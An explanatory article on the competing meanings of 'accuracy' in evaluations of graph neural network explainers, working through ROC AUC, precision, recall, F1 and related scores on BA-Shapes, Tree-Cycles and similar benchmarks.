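# What "accuracy" means in evaluations of graph neural network explainers

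## How a GNN explanation is scored against a known answer

Researchers use "accuracy" to refer to several different scores for graph neural network explainers. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions about graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges (such as atoms and chemical bonds, or people and their friendships). An explainer is a method that identifies which parts of a graph a trained GNN relied on for a particular prediction. To test an explainer, researchers usually run it on artificial graphs in which they have planted the right answer, then measure how closely its output matches that answer. They can measure this match in several reasonable ways, which can rank the same two explainers in opposite orders.

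*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues, 2021) found that papers use "wildly differing definitions" of "accuracy". Depending on the paper, it could mean the chance that a true edge gets a higher score than some other edge, the rate at which explanations match the true edges, or the proportion of explanations that are correct.

### What an explainer produces

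*GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) describes each layer of a GNN as three computations. The network first computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes from their current representations, which are lists of numbers. It then combines each node's incoming messages into one, for instance by adding them up. Finally, it merges the combined message with the node's previous representation to get a new one. After one layer, a node's representation depends on its direct neighbours, and after two layers it also depends on their neighbours. A three-layer GNN therefore cannot use anything more than three steps away from the node whose label it is predicting.

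The part of the graph within that reach is the node's computation graph. It contains everything the GNN could have used, so an explainer only has to search there, and its edges are the candidates for inclusion in the explanation. (Some explainers select nodes or node features instead. The scoring works in the same way, with nodes in place of edges.)

Most explainers give each candidate edge an importance score. Ying and colleagues' GNNExplainer assigns every edge of the computation graph a weight between 0 and 1. It then tunes the weights so that the GNN, running on the weighted graph, still gives a high probability to its original prediction. A penalty on the total weight pushes edges that contribute little towards 0. The final weights form a soft mask, which gives every edge a graded score. Other explainers produce a hard mask, which either includes or excludes each edge or node.

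People need a small subgraph to look at, so a soft mask eventually has to become a hard one. *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.config*, from the widely used GNN library PyTorch Geometric, has an option that sets scores below a chosen value to 0 and the others to 1. Another option keeps only the k highest-scored edges and sets them to 1. A third keeps the original scores of the top k edges and sets the rest to 0, so fewer edges remain but the mask is still soft.

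These choices can produce very different explanations from the same mask. If every score is below 0.5, a cut-off of 0.5 returns no edges, while a top-six rule returns six. Ying and colleagues used the highest threshold that still left a connected piece of at least a required size around the node being explained, and they kept all tied edges. On artificial graphs they set the required size to the size of the true answer, which Himmelhuber and colleagues criticise as a leak because that size is unknown for real data.

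### The planted answers

Two of the artificial graphs that Ying and colleagues built, BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, became standard tests for explainers.

BA-Shapes starts from a Barabási–Albert graph of 300 nodes, a random graph that grows one node at a time, with new nodes more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Ying and colleagues attached 80 copies of a small house-shaped pattern, or motif, to randomly chosen nodes of this graph. Each house has five nodes and six edges. In Debian's *ba_shapes.py*, a copy of code that generates the dataset, four nodes form a square and a fifth, the roof, connects to the two upper corners. The full graph has 300 + 80 × 5 = 700 nodes, plus some random edges added as noise. The GNN has to sort the nodes into four classes: top of a house, middle of a house, bottom of a house, or not in a house.

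Tree-Cycles has a balanced binary tree of eight levels as its base, and 80 rings of six nodes as its motifs. It has only two classes, one for nodes in a ring and one for nodes in the tree.

Not all copies of these datasets follow this recipe. DGL, another GNN library, attaches 60 rings by default in its *TreeCycleDataset*. *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2022) lists 871 nodes for Tree-Cycles, which also fits 60 rings, because a binary tree of height eight has 511 nodes and 60 six-node rings add 360. The number of random edges added as noise varies too. Ying and colleagues added 0.1N to BA-Shapes, which is 70 if N is the number of nodes. DGL's *BAShapeDataset* adds 1% of the existing edges by default, or about 20.

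The motif serves as the ground-truth explanation because the researchers used it to assign the labels. A node belongs to the class "top of a house" only because it is at the top of a planted house. In DGL's versions, every node also has the same feature value, so a GNN can only tell the classes apart by the pattern of links. A three-layer GNN can use the whole motif when it classifies any node in it, because two nodes are at most three steps apart in a six-node ring and at most two in a house.

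Nodes outside the motifs have no comparable answer. A tree node has its label because it is not in a ring, and no particular set of edges is responsible for that. Lucic and colleagues therefore compute accuracy only for nodes that the GNN predicted to be in a motif, and they say that earlier papers did the same. They used artificial graphs because they knew of no real node-classification dataset with ground-truth explanations.

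The researchers know how they made the labels, but not necessarily how the GNN predicts them. For example, it might recognise a roof from the triangle alone. Evaluations on these benchmarks mostly assume that the GNN relies on the same structure the researchers used to make the labels.

### Counting right and wrong edges

Once the motif is the accepted answer, judging an explanation becomes a problem of binary classification. Each candidate edge is either in the motif or not, and the explanation either includes it or leaves it out. *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2021) states the usual convention: edges inside the motif are positives, and every connection outside it is a negative. Under this convention even the edge that ties a house to the base graph counts as a wrong answer. There are four possible outcomes:

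- A true positive (TP) is a motif edge that the explanation includes.
- A false positive (FP) is an edge outside the motif that the explanation includes.
- A false negative (FN) is a motif edge that the explanation leaves out.
- A true negative (TN) is an edge outside the motif that the explanation leaves out.

Suppose that a node's computation graph has 100 edges and that 6 of them are true, as with a house or a six-node ring. Explainer A produces a soft mask whose scores rank the true edges 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 and 12. It returns its top six edges, which include four true edges and two wrong ones, and misses the true edges at ranks 9 and 12, so TP = 4, FP = 2, FN = 2 and TN = 92.

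Explainer B produces a hard mask with just two edges, both true, so TP = 2, FP = 0, FN = 4 and TN = 94.

The score closest to the everyday meaning of "accuracy" is classification accuracy, the share of all candidate edges that the explanation labels correctly:

classification accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

A gets (4 + 92) / 100 = 0.96 and B gets (2 + 94) / 100 = 0.96. They tie because each makes four mistakes, although A wrongly includes two edges and misses two, while B misses four. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) describes accuracy roughly as marking the top k edges as positive and the rest as negative, then comparing these marks with the true labels.

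An explanation with no edges has TN = 94 and FN = 6, so its classification accuracy is 0.94, only 0.02 below A and B. An explanation with six wrong edges still scores 88 / 100 = 0.88. Nearly all of the score comes from edges outside the answer, most of which are easy to leave out. *Zorro* (2021), a paper on an explainer that selects nodes, describes the same problem for a five-node house in a much larger computation graph, where a trivial selection, or sometimes an empty one, can reach high accuracy.

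Precision and recall avoid this by leaving out the true negatives:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Precision is the share of the returned edges that are true, and recall is the share of the true edges that the explanation returns. For A, both are 4 / 6 = 0.67. For B, precision is 2 / 2 = 1.00 and recall is 2 / 6 = 0.33. Each measure is easy to maximize on its own. Returning all 100 edges gives a recall of 1, and returning only one edge gives a precision of 1 as long as that edge is true.

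The F1 score and the Jaccard index each combine the two kinds of mistake in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Jaccard index = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

A has an F1 of 8 / 12 = 0.67 and a Jaccard index of 4 / 8 = 0.50. B has an F1 of 4 / 8 = 0.50 and a Jaccard index of 2 / 6 = 0.33. The two measures always rank explanations of a single prediction in the same order, because the Jaccard index equals F1 / (2 − F1). But the Jaccard index gives a partial match a lower score than F1 does, so a Jaccard index from one paper cannot be compared directly with an F1 from another.

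A's precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67 because it returns exactly as many edges as there are true ones. Each wrong edge therefore takes the place of a true one, so FP = FN and the three formulas give the same result. Some evaluators fix the size of the explanation. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) uses the Jaccard index between the k highest-scored nodes and the true nodes as its main score, with k set to the number of true nodes, so that nobody has to choose a threshold and only a perfect match scores 1. Under such a rule, B could not return just two edges.

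Even the count of false negatives can depend on the evaluator. *BetaExplainer* (2024), which gives formulas for classification accuracy, F1 and Jaccard, counts false negatives in two ways for some of its datasets. One count covers only the true edges present in the input graph. The other also includes true edges missing from the graph, which no explainer could have found. If the full answer in the example had eight edges, two of them absent from the graph, A's recall would drop from 4 / 6 = 0.67 to 4 / 8 = 0.50 with no change in the explanation.

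A stricter approach is to judge each explanation as a whole. Lucic and colleagues call an explanation correct if all its edges lie inside the motifs, and they report the proportion of explanations that pass. B passes, but A fails because its edges at ranks 3 and 6 lie outside the motifs, even though A found twice as many true edges as B.

### Scoring the ranking instead of the selection

All of the scores so far need a hard mask. It is also possible to score the soft mask directly, by asking whether the true edges tend to come before the others. The most common measure of this kind is ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows what happens as the cut-off moves from the highest score to the lowest: recall is on the vertical axis, and the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is on the horizontal one. The area underneath equals the probability that a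 randomly chosen true edge has a higher score than a randomly chosen other edge, with ties counting half:

ROC AUC = (pairs with the true edge higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs of a true edge and another edge

The example has 6 × 94 = 564 such pairs. We can find A's score by counting how many of the 94 other edges come before each true edge.

| Rank of the true edge | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
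| Other edges ranked above it | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Precision down to this rank | 1/1 | 2/2 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 5/9 | 6/12 |

The counts in the middle row add up to 12 pairs in the wrong order, so A's ROC AUC is (564 − 12) / 564 = 0.979. A random ranking would average 0.5.

The ROC AUC of 0.979 looks far better than the precision of 0.67, again because there are so many irrelevant edges. Of the 94 irrelevant edges, 88 are below rank 12, and all six true edges rank above them. This accounts for 6 × 88 = 528 of the 564 pairs. If A had ordered its first twelve edges as badly as possible, with the six wrong edges at ranks 1 to 6 and the six true ones at ranks 7 to 12, its ROC AUC would still be 528 / 564 = 0.936, even though none of the top six edges would belong to the motif.

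Average precision is more sensitive to what happens at the top of the list. It summarises the curve of precision against recall, and evaluators often report it as PR AUC, the area under that curve. scikit-learn's *average_precision_score*, from the documentation of a standard machine-learning library, gives the formula

AP = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

where Pₙ and Rₙ are the precision and recall at the nth cut-off. Recall only rises when the cut-off passes a true edge. If there are no ties, the formula therefore amounts to averaging the precisions in the bottom row of the table: (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.80 + 0.556 + 0.50) / 6 = 0.77. With the six wrong edges in front, the average precision would be 0.35, against the ROC AUC of 0.936. A random ordering of these 100 edges averages about 0.10.

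"Area under the precision–recall curve" can be calculated in more than one way. Connecting the points of A's curve with straight lines gives an area of 0.75 instead of 0.77. scikit-learn avoids this interpolation because it can be too optimistic, though here the straight lines give the lower figure.

Explainer B only gives each edge a yes or no, but its ROC AUC can still be computed by scoring its two edges 1 and the other 98 edges 0. The two true edges it returned score higher in all 188 of their comparisons with false edges, and the four it missed tie in all 376 of theirs. With ties counting as half, the ROC AUC is (188 + 188) / 564 = 0.67. B's average precision on the same basis is 0.37. Part of B's deficit comes from its output format. If an evaluator scored A's hard mask instead of its soft one, A's ROC AUC would fall from 0.979 to 0.82, even though the top six edges would be the same.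 A difference in ROC AUC between a soft-mask explainer and a hard-mask explainer therefore partly reflects how much detail each one gives.

| Measure | Explainer A | Explainer B | Empty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.67 | 1.00 | undefined (0/0) |
| Recall | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Jaccard index | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |
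| ROC AUC | 0.979 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Average precision | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Wholly inside the motif | no | yes | no edges to judge |

A and B tie on classification accuracy. B does better on precision and on whether the explanation lies wholly inside the motif, and A does better on every other measure. A is probably the better explainer for someone who wants to see the complete pattern behind a prediction, and B for someone who wants a few edges that are sure to matter.

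Standard software can return several of these numbers at once, computed from different versions of the mask. The function in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.basic* computes accuracy, precision, recall and F1 after applying a cut-off, 0.5 by default, but computes ROC AUC from the raw scores. If A's scores all lay between 0 and 0.4, the function would return a classification accuracy of 0.94, a recall of 0 and a ROC AUC of 0.979. Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant could change the accuracy and recall but not the ROC AUC.

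### The effect of the number of candidates

Some of these scores also depend on the number of candidate edges, here 100. If the computation graph had 900 more irrelevant edges and A ranked them all at the bottom, A's classification accuracy would rise from 0.96 to 0.996 and its ROC AUC from 0.979 to 0.998. Its precision, recall, F1, Jaccard index and average precision would not change, because irrelevant edges don't affect these metrics if the explanation leaves them out and they rank below every true edge.

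For three-layer GNNs, Lucic and colleagues report an average of 19 edges per computation graph in Tree-Cycles and 1,106 in BA-Shapes, with six true edges in both. An empty explanation would therefore have a classification accuracy of about 0.68 on Tree-Cycles and 0.995 on BA-Shapes. These figures are rough because the averages cover all nodes, not just those in motifs. An explainer with a classification accuracy of 0.90 would do much better than an empty explanation on Tree-Cycles but worse than one on BA-Shapes.

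The set of candidate edges may differ between papers even for the same benchmark. Ying and colleagues say their computation graphs have fewer than 100 nodes, whereas Lucic and colleagues count an average of 304 nodes for BA-Shapes. Classification accuracy or ROC AUC is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the number of candidate edges.

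## GNNExplainer and PGExplainer: true edges as labels, importance as scores

The GNNExplainer paper gave later authors a definition of explanation accuracy to copy. Ying and colleagues treated explanation as binary classification of edges, with the planted motif's edges as the positive labels and the explainer's importance weights as the prediction scores. An explainer does well if it gives motif edges high scores.

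The definition doesn't name a statistic. The same labels and scores could give a ROC AUC, an average precision, or a classification accuracy at some cut-off, which were 0.979, 0.77 and 0.96 for explainer A in the earlier example. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) name the statistic a year later in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, the paper that introduced PGExplainer. They follow the same set-up, adopt "AUC" as their metric, and reprint all twelve scores from the GNNExplainer paper unchanged under the heading "Explanation AUC". By convention, AUC without a qualifier means ROC AUC, and Himmelhuber and colleagues also read the definition that way.

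### The scores and the headline gains

GNNExplainer optimises a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer instead trains one neural network on many predictions, and this network can score the edges of graphs outside its training set.

Between them, the two papers compare GNNExplainer and PGExplainer with three simpler methods. Grad uses the gradient of the GNN's loss with respect to each edge, which measures how much the loss would change if the edge's weight changed slightly. Att trains a graph attention network, a GNN that learns a weight for every edge, and averages this weight across layers. Gradient, which only Luo and colleagues use, computes an importance for each node and gives each edge the average importance of its two end nodes.

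Together, the two papers report explanation scores for four datasets besides BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles. BA-Community joins two BA-Shapes graphs and adds node features. Tree-Grid replaces the rings of Tree-Cycles with three-by-three grids. BA-2motifs has many small graphs, each containing either a house or a five-node ring, and the GNN has to classify each graph by which one it contains. MUTAG contains 4,337 real molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium.

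| Dataset | Grad | Att | Gradient | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.882 | 0.815 | – | 0.925 | 0.963 |
| BA-Community | 0.750 | 0.739 | – | 0.836 | 0.945 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.905 | 0.824 | – | 0.948 | 0.987 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.612 | 0.667 | – | 0.875 | 0.907 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.717 | 0.674 | 0.773 | 0.742 | 0.926 |
| MUTAG | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.653 | 0.727 | 0.873 |

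Ying and colleagues report that GNNExplainer beats the baselines by 17.1% on average and by up to 43.0%. Both figures are percentages of a baseline's score, not percentage points. The 43.0% comes from Tree-Grid, where GNNExplainer scores 0.875 and Grad, the weaker baseline, scores 0.612. The difference is 26.3 percentage points, or 43.0% of Grad's score. The gain over Att on the same dataset is 31.2%. The 17.1% matches the mean of eight relative gains, one for each baseline on each dataset. The mean gain over only the better baseline on each dataset is 13.1%, or 9.5 points.

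PGExplainer's headline gains are up to 13.0% in node classification and up to 24.7% in graph classification. Both are relative gains over GNNExplainer, the first on BA-Community (10.9 points) and the second on BA-2motifs (18.4 points). Luo and colleagues describe the 24.7% as an improvement over "the leading baseline", but Gradient has the highest baseline score on BA-2motifs, and the gain over it is 19.8%. For MUTAG, the other graph-classification dataset, they do use the highest baseline, Grad, and get 11.5%. The gain over GNNExplainer there would be 20.1%.

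A relative gain in ROC AUC also tends to look small when the baseline is already high. ROC AUC is the share of pairs of a true edge and another edge that the explainer orders correctly. On Tree-Cycles, PGExplainer improves on GNNExplainer by 4.1%, which cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs by three quarters, from 5.2% to 1.3%. On Tree-Grid, GNNExplainer's gain over Grad is about ten times larger, at 43.0%, but it cuts the share of wrongly ordered pairs by less, about two thirds, from 38.8% to 12.5%.

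Some of these scores are not strictly comparable. Att works only with a graph attention network, so both papers trained a separate GNN for it to explain. Luo and colleagues ran PGExplainer ten times, but their figures for the other methods on the four node-classification datasets match the older paper's to the third decimal, so they probably copied those figures. Their text says Tree-Cycles has 80 rings, but their table of dataset sizes lists 871 nodes, which fits 60 rings. PGExplainer may therefore have been tested on a smaller graph than the one used for the baseline scores.

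### Which edges count as true

Luo and colleagues label "edges inside motifs" as positive and all others as negative. This is clear if the computation graph contains one motif. But in BA-Shapes, two houses can be attached to the same base node or to neighbouring ones, and in a three-layer GNN, the computation graph of a node in one house can then include edges in the other. The wording doesn't specify whether those edges are positives.

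This choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose that in the 100-edge example, the six edges that A ranks lowest form a second house. If only the first house counts, A's ROC AUC is still 0.979. If both houses count, there are 12 true edges and 88 others, which makes 1,056 pairs. The first six true edges rank above the other edge in 516 of their 528 pairs and the second six in none, so the ROC AUC is 516 / 1,056 = 0.49. That is slightly below the 0.5 expected from a random ranking, even if A was right to ignore the neighbour's house.

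The papers also differ on which parts of a MUTAG molecule count as the correct explanation. Ying and colleagues did not score explanations of molecules numerically, but they praised GNNExplainer for identifying carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂. Luo and colleagues noticed that carbon rings are common in both mutagenic and harmless molecules, so they counted only the two chemical groups as true. They also left out the harmless molecules, which have no motif. In their illustration, GNNExplainer returns the carbon rings and part of an NO₂ group. Ying and colleagues would have counted the rings as a success, but Luo and colleagues count them as false positives, which probably contributes to GNNExplainer's score of 0.727.

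### What ROC AUC ignores

ROC AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If one soft mask scores six of 100 edges near 1 and the rest near 0, and another ranks the edges in the same order but scores them all between 0.90 and 1.00, both masks have the same ROC AUC. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the first returns six edges and the second returns the whole computation graph.

The size of the final explanation has no effect either. From A's ranking, a user could take the first two edges, the first six or the first twenty:

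| Edges returned | True edges among them | Precision | Recall | ROC AUC of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.979 |
| 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.979 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.979 |

One NeurIPS reviewer of the GNNExplainer paper by Ying and colleagues called the threshold arbitrary, asked how it affected the different methods, and saw no justification for the chosen number of edges. Another asked how the results would change with the permitted size of the explanation, and whether the size limit might be shaping the explanations. The accuracy table can't be used to answer these questions, because its scores are based on the importance weights, not the selected subgraphs. The threshold does affect the paper's pictures of houses and rings, which show what a user would see.

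ROC AUC does depend on the number of candidate edges, as the earlier example with 900 extra edges showed. To see what a ROC AUC means for the list of edges, we can turn it back into a count:

average number of other edges above a true edge = (1 − ROC AUC) × number of other edges

For A this gives 0.021 × 94 = 2. GNNExplainer has similar scores on BA-Shapes (0.925) and Tree-Cycles (0.948), but Lucic and colleagues counted an average of 1,106 edges per computation graph in BA-Shapes and 19 in Tree-Cycles. At those sizes, a true edge would have, on average, about 82 other edges ranked above it on BA-Shapes and fewer than one on Tree-Cycles. These figures are rough, since Ying and colleagues describe smaller computation graphs. The average of 82 might also reflect one or two true edges that the explainer ranked very low.

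### Averaging or pooling

A table entry such as 0.925 summarises explanations for many nodes. It can be the average of the ROC AUCs computed for each node, or a single ROC AUC computed on the pooled edges from all the nodes.

Suppose two nodes each have a computation graph with one true edge and one false edge. The explainer scores the true and false edges 0.9 and 0.6 for the first node, and 0.5 and 0.2 for the second. Both rankings are perfect, so the average of the per-node ROC AUCs is 1.00. Pooling the edges creates four pairs of a true edge and a false edge, and in one of them the second node's true edge (0.5) scores below the first node's false edge (0.6). The pooled ROC AUC is therefore 3/4 = 0.75.

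Pooling can also raise the score. Suppose the explainer gives one node's two true edges 0.8 and 0.9 and its false edge 0.95, and gives another node's true edge 0.1 and its two false edges 0.2 and 0.3. Within each node, every false edge ranks above every true edge, so the average of the two nodes' scores is 0. In the pooled list, the first node's true edges rank above the second node's false edges, so 4 of the 9 pairs of a true and a false edge are in the right order and the score is 4/9.

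Neither paper specifies which method it used in its description of the metric. The standard deviations for PGExplainer don't help, because they describe variation between ten repeats of the experiment, not between nodes. The choice could affect the comparison between the two explainers. GNNExplainer optimises each mask separately, so a score of 0.6 may not mean the same thing for two different nodes. PGExplainer's scores all come from one network, so they are more likely to share a scale. Pooling scores across nodes could therefore put PGExplainer ahead even if both explainers ranked the edges equally well within every computation graph.

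Pooling also changes how much each node counts. A node with 1,000 candidate edges has far more influence on a pooled score than a node with 20, whereas an average of per-node scores weights them equally. A graph with no true edges has no ROC AUC of its own, but its edges can still enter a pooled list as negatives.

### Attempts to get the same numbers again

Lars Holdijk and three co-authors published a reproduction of PGExplainer in 2021. According to *A Meta-Learning Approach for Training Explainable Graph Neural Networks*, they could not replicate the original result on Tree-Grid. That paper proposes MATE, a way of training GNNs so that explainers do better on them, and it builds on the reproduction's code. It also calls ROC AUC "explanation accuracy". As a baseline, its authors ran both explainers on normally trained GNNs, with the settings that Holdijk and his co-authors had tuned:

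| Dataset | GNNExplainer, original | GNNExplainer, rerun | PGExplainer, original | PGExplainer, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 0.925 | 0.763 | 0.963 | 0.997 |
| BA-Community | 0.836 | 0.640 | 0.945 | 0.868 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.948 | 0.479 | 0.987 | 0.793 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.875 | 0.668 | 0.907 | 0.423 |
| BA-2motifs | 0.742 | 0.491 | 0.926 | 0.101 |
| MUTAG | 0.727 | 0.637 | 0.873 | 0.811 |

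GNNExplainer scored lower in the rerun on all six datasets, and on Tree-Cycles it fell from 0.948 to slightly below chance. PGExplainer fell on five of the six. In the original results it beat GNNExplainer on every dataset, but in the rerun it lost on Tree-Grid and BA-2motifs. Its 0.101 on BA-2motifs is much worse than random. A true edge outranked another edge in only about one comparison in ten, so reversing the ranking would have given about 0.90.

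The trained GNN seems to account for part of the difference. Training the GNNs with MATE instead raised PGExplainer's score from 0.423 to 0.853 on Tree-Grid and from 0.101 to 0.963 on BA-2motifs, while the GNNs classified about as well as before. The printed standard deviations may also be too small to cover this source of variation. For PGExplainer on Tree-Cycles, two tables in the paper report the same MATE settings but different scores, 0.870 ± 0.011 and 0.900 ± 0.006.

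The same experiments included SubgraphX, an explainer that gives equal importance to every edge it selects. It scored only 0.548 on BA-Shapes, against 0.763 for GNNExplainer. For a yes-or-no mask like this, the formula for ROC AUC reduces to

ROC AUC = ½ + ½ × (recall − false positive rate)

A score of 0.548 thus means recall was about 10 percentage points higher than the false positive rate. That is a weak result, though the hard mask may explain part of the gap between this score and GNNExplainer's, as it did for explainer B.

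### Himmelhuber and colleagues' test of GNNExplainer

Himmelhuber and colleagues examined how informative a high ROC AUC is about the explanation a user receives. They trained a three-layer GNN on BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles, ran GNNExplainer, and scored the same explanations by ROC AUC, PR AUC and recall. They measured recall for final explanations of 6 edges (the size of the true answer) and 20 edges. Standard deviations, where reported, are in brackets.

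| Nodes explained | ROC AUC | PR AUC | Recall, 6 edges | Recall, 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a house | 0.98 (0.07) | 0.69 (0.19) | 0.65 (0.18) | 0.98 |
| Shoulder of a house | 0.98 (0.91) | 0.51 (0.19) | 0.51 (0.13) | 0.82 |
| Bottom of a house | 0.93 (0.18) | 0.56 (0.22) | 0.57 (0.21) | 0.75 |
| Ring | 0.71 (0.22) | 0.55 (0.16) | 0.52 (0.14) | 0.97 |

The gap is widest for the shoulder nodes, where ROC AUC is 0.98 but a six-edge explanation contains on average only about three of the six true edges. The PR AUC of 0.51 reflects this much better. Himmelhuber and colleagues say ROC AUC is too optimistic because the many true negatives keep the false positive rate low.

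Raising the limit from 6 to 20 edges recovers most of the missing house edges but adds many irrelevant ones. For shoulder nodes, a recall of 0.82 means that about five of the 20 returned edges are true, a precision of roughly 0.25. For ring nodes, the recall of 0.97 is weak evidence that the explainer finds the right edges. If computation graphs in Tree-Cycles average 19 edges, as Lucic and colleagues found, a limit of 20 often returns the whole graph.

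The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.91 for shoulder nodes, which is impossible because values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.98 cannot have a standard deviation above about 0.14. It also describes false negatives as edges that are in the final explanation but not in the true answer. Those are false positives, and using them in the formula for recall would give precision instead. For explanations of 6 edges this makes no difference, because the true answer also has 6 edges and precision therefore equals recall. At 20 edges, precision could not exceed 6 / 20 = 0.30, so the figures of 0.75 to 0.98 for house nodes must be recall, and the mistake appears to be only in the description.

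The ROC AUCs also differ across the three sets of experiments. For GNNExplainer on Tree-Cycles, the original paper reports 0.948, Himmelhuber and colleagues report 0.71, and the MATE paper reports 0.479. Himmelhuber and colleagues label their scores as averages and give standard deviations for each type of node, so they probably computed a ROC AUC for each node. Some of the disagreement could arise because the other groups pooled the edges from all nodes, if they did so, and some could come from differences in the GNNs and the explainer's settings.

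### Whether PR AUC is the better measure

Himmelhuber and colleagues propose reporting PR AUC in place of ROC AUC, because of the imbalance between the few true edges and the many others. The imbalance alone does not inflate ROC AUC, though. What matters is where the additional false edges land in the ranking. Compare the 900 easy edges from before with a different change to the 100-edge example, in which ten edges with the same score replace each of the 94 other edges:

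| Candidate edges | ROC AUC | Average precision | True edges in the first six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 0.979 | 0.77 | 4 |
| 900 more, all at the bottom | 0.998 | 0.77 | 4 |
| Ten copies of each other edge | 0.979 | 0.45 | 2 |

If each false edge is replaced by ten copies, the imbalance grows tenfold, but ROC AUC stays the same because the share of true-false pairs in the wrong order is unchanged. Average precision drops because each true edge below the second has ten times as many false edges above it. In both variants, average precision, unlike ROC AUC, follows what happens in the first six edges.

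The two measures also weight mistakes differently. If A's true edge at rank 2 swapped places with the false edge at rank 3, or its true edge at rank 12 with the false edge at rank 13, one more pair would be in the wrong order. Either swap would lower ROC AUC by 1 / 564, or 0.002. The first would lower average precision by 0.056 and the second by 0.006. Since people only look at the first few edges of an explanation, average precision's heavier penalty for mistakes near the top seems right. It would be less appropriate for someone who wanted to use the whole ranking.

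PR AUC is harder to compare across datasets than ROC AUC, because the average precision expected from a random ranking depends on the share of true edges. The expected ROC AUC of a random ranking is 0.5 regardless of the number of candidates. The expected average precision is about 0.41 with 6 true edges out of 19, as in an average computation graph in Tree-Cycles, and about 0.01 with 6 out of 1,106, as in BA-Shapes.

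GNNExplainer's PR AUC is slightly higher for ring nodes (0.55) than for shoulder nodes (0.51), but its ROC AUC is far higher for shoulder nodes (0.98 against 0.71). If the average sizes apply, its PR AUC for ring nodes is only about a quarter of the way from a random ranking's score to a perfect one, while its PR AUC for shoulder nodes is about halfway, so ROC AUC gives the more sensible order here. PR AUC is therefore best for comparing explainers on the same candidate edges, and any comparison between datasets needs to include the random score.

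Himmelhuber and colleagues object that ROC AUC evaluates "just the ranking", but PR AUC, one of their proposals, also depends only on the order of the edges, so it doesn't solve the problem of the cut-off either. Their other proposal, recall at a stated size, evaluates the final explanation. They suggest choosing that size by a grid search on a test set instead of setting it to the size of the motif. Recall never falls as the explanation grows, so it would always favour the largest size, and the search would need a different criterion.

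### The same name in 2026

In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) still describe ROC AUC against the ground-truth explanations as a measure of an explanation's accuracy, which they also call "plausibility". They study self-interpretable GNNs, which produce an explanation first and then base their prediction on it.

The same paper also reports "Accuracy (ACC)", the share of graphs that the GNN classifies correctly from the explanation. ROC AUC and ACC can move in opposite directions, so whether a change makes explanations more accurate depends on which metric "accuracy" refers to. Tai and colleagues propose a correction that runs the model again on its own explanation and lowers the score of any edge whose importance has changed. For a graph attention network on BENZENE, a dataset of molecules, the correction raised ROC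 AUC from 83.51% to 87.39% but lowered ACC from 91.60% to 91.39%.

Tai and colleagues report ROC AUC gains of "up to 3.9%", which matches this BENZENE result in percentage points. The same gain would be 4.6% by the convention of the GNNExplainer and PGExplainer papers.

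## Zorro and the surveys: two readings of "matching rate"

Researchers who surveyed the field did not settle on one meaning of accuracy either. *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the "matching rate" between the important edges in an explanation and those in the ground truth, and lists general accuracy, the F1 score and ROC AUC as common ways to compare them.

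"Matching rate" has at least two natural readings. It could mean the share of true edges that the explanation finds, which is the top-K match rate if the explanation consists of the K highest-scored edges. It could also mean classification accuracy, the share of all candidate edges on which the explanation and the ground truth agree. Explainer A in the earlier example found four of the six true edges among 100 candidates, so it scores 0.67 on the first reading and 0.96 on the second.

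In their own experiments, Yuan and colleagues used neither. They computed ROC AUC and printed it under the heading "Accuracy":

| Explainer | BA-Shapes | BA-Community |
|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP | 0.924 | 0.836 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.879 | 0.919 |
| GNN-GI | 0.837 | 0.829 |
| PGExplainer | 0.715 | 0.684 |
| DeepLift | 0.570 | 0.419 |

DeepLift, a method borrowed from image recognition, has a matching rate of 42% on BA-Community. This means it ranks a true edge above another edge in 42% of comparisons, which is worse than a random ranking. A reader who took "matching rate" literally would conclude instead that DeepLift finds 42% of the true edges.

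Using ROC AUC also led Yuan and colleagues to leave out SubgraphX, because it returns a subgraph instead of graded edge scores. Yet SubgraphX did best in their tests of how much the GNN's prediction depends on the explanation. Either reading of "matching rate" would have allowed them to include it.

Later surveys group the measures differently. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022) and *A Survey of Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2022) each use the name for two measures, but not the same two. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* uses it for only one and lists ROC AUC separately.

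| Survey | Meaning of "accuracy" | Score of explainer A |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Classification accuracy, F1 or ROC AUC | 0.96, 0.67 or 0.979 |
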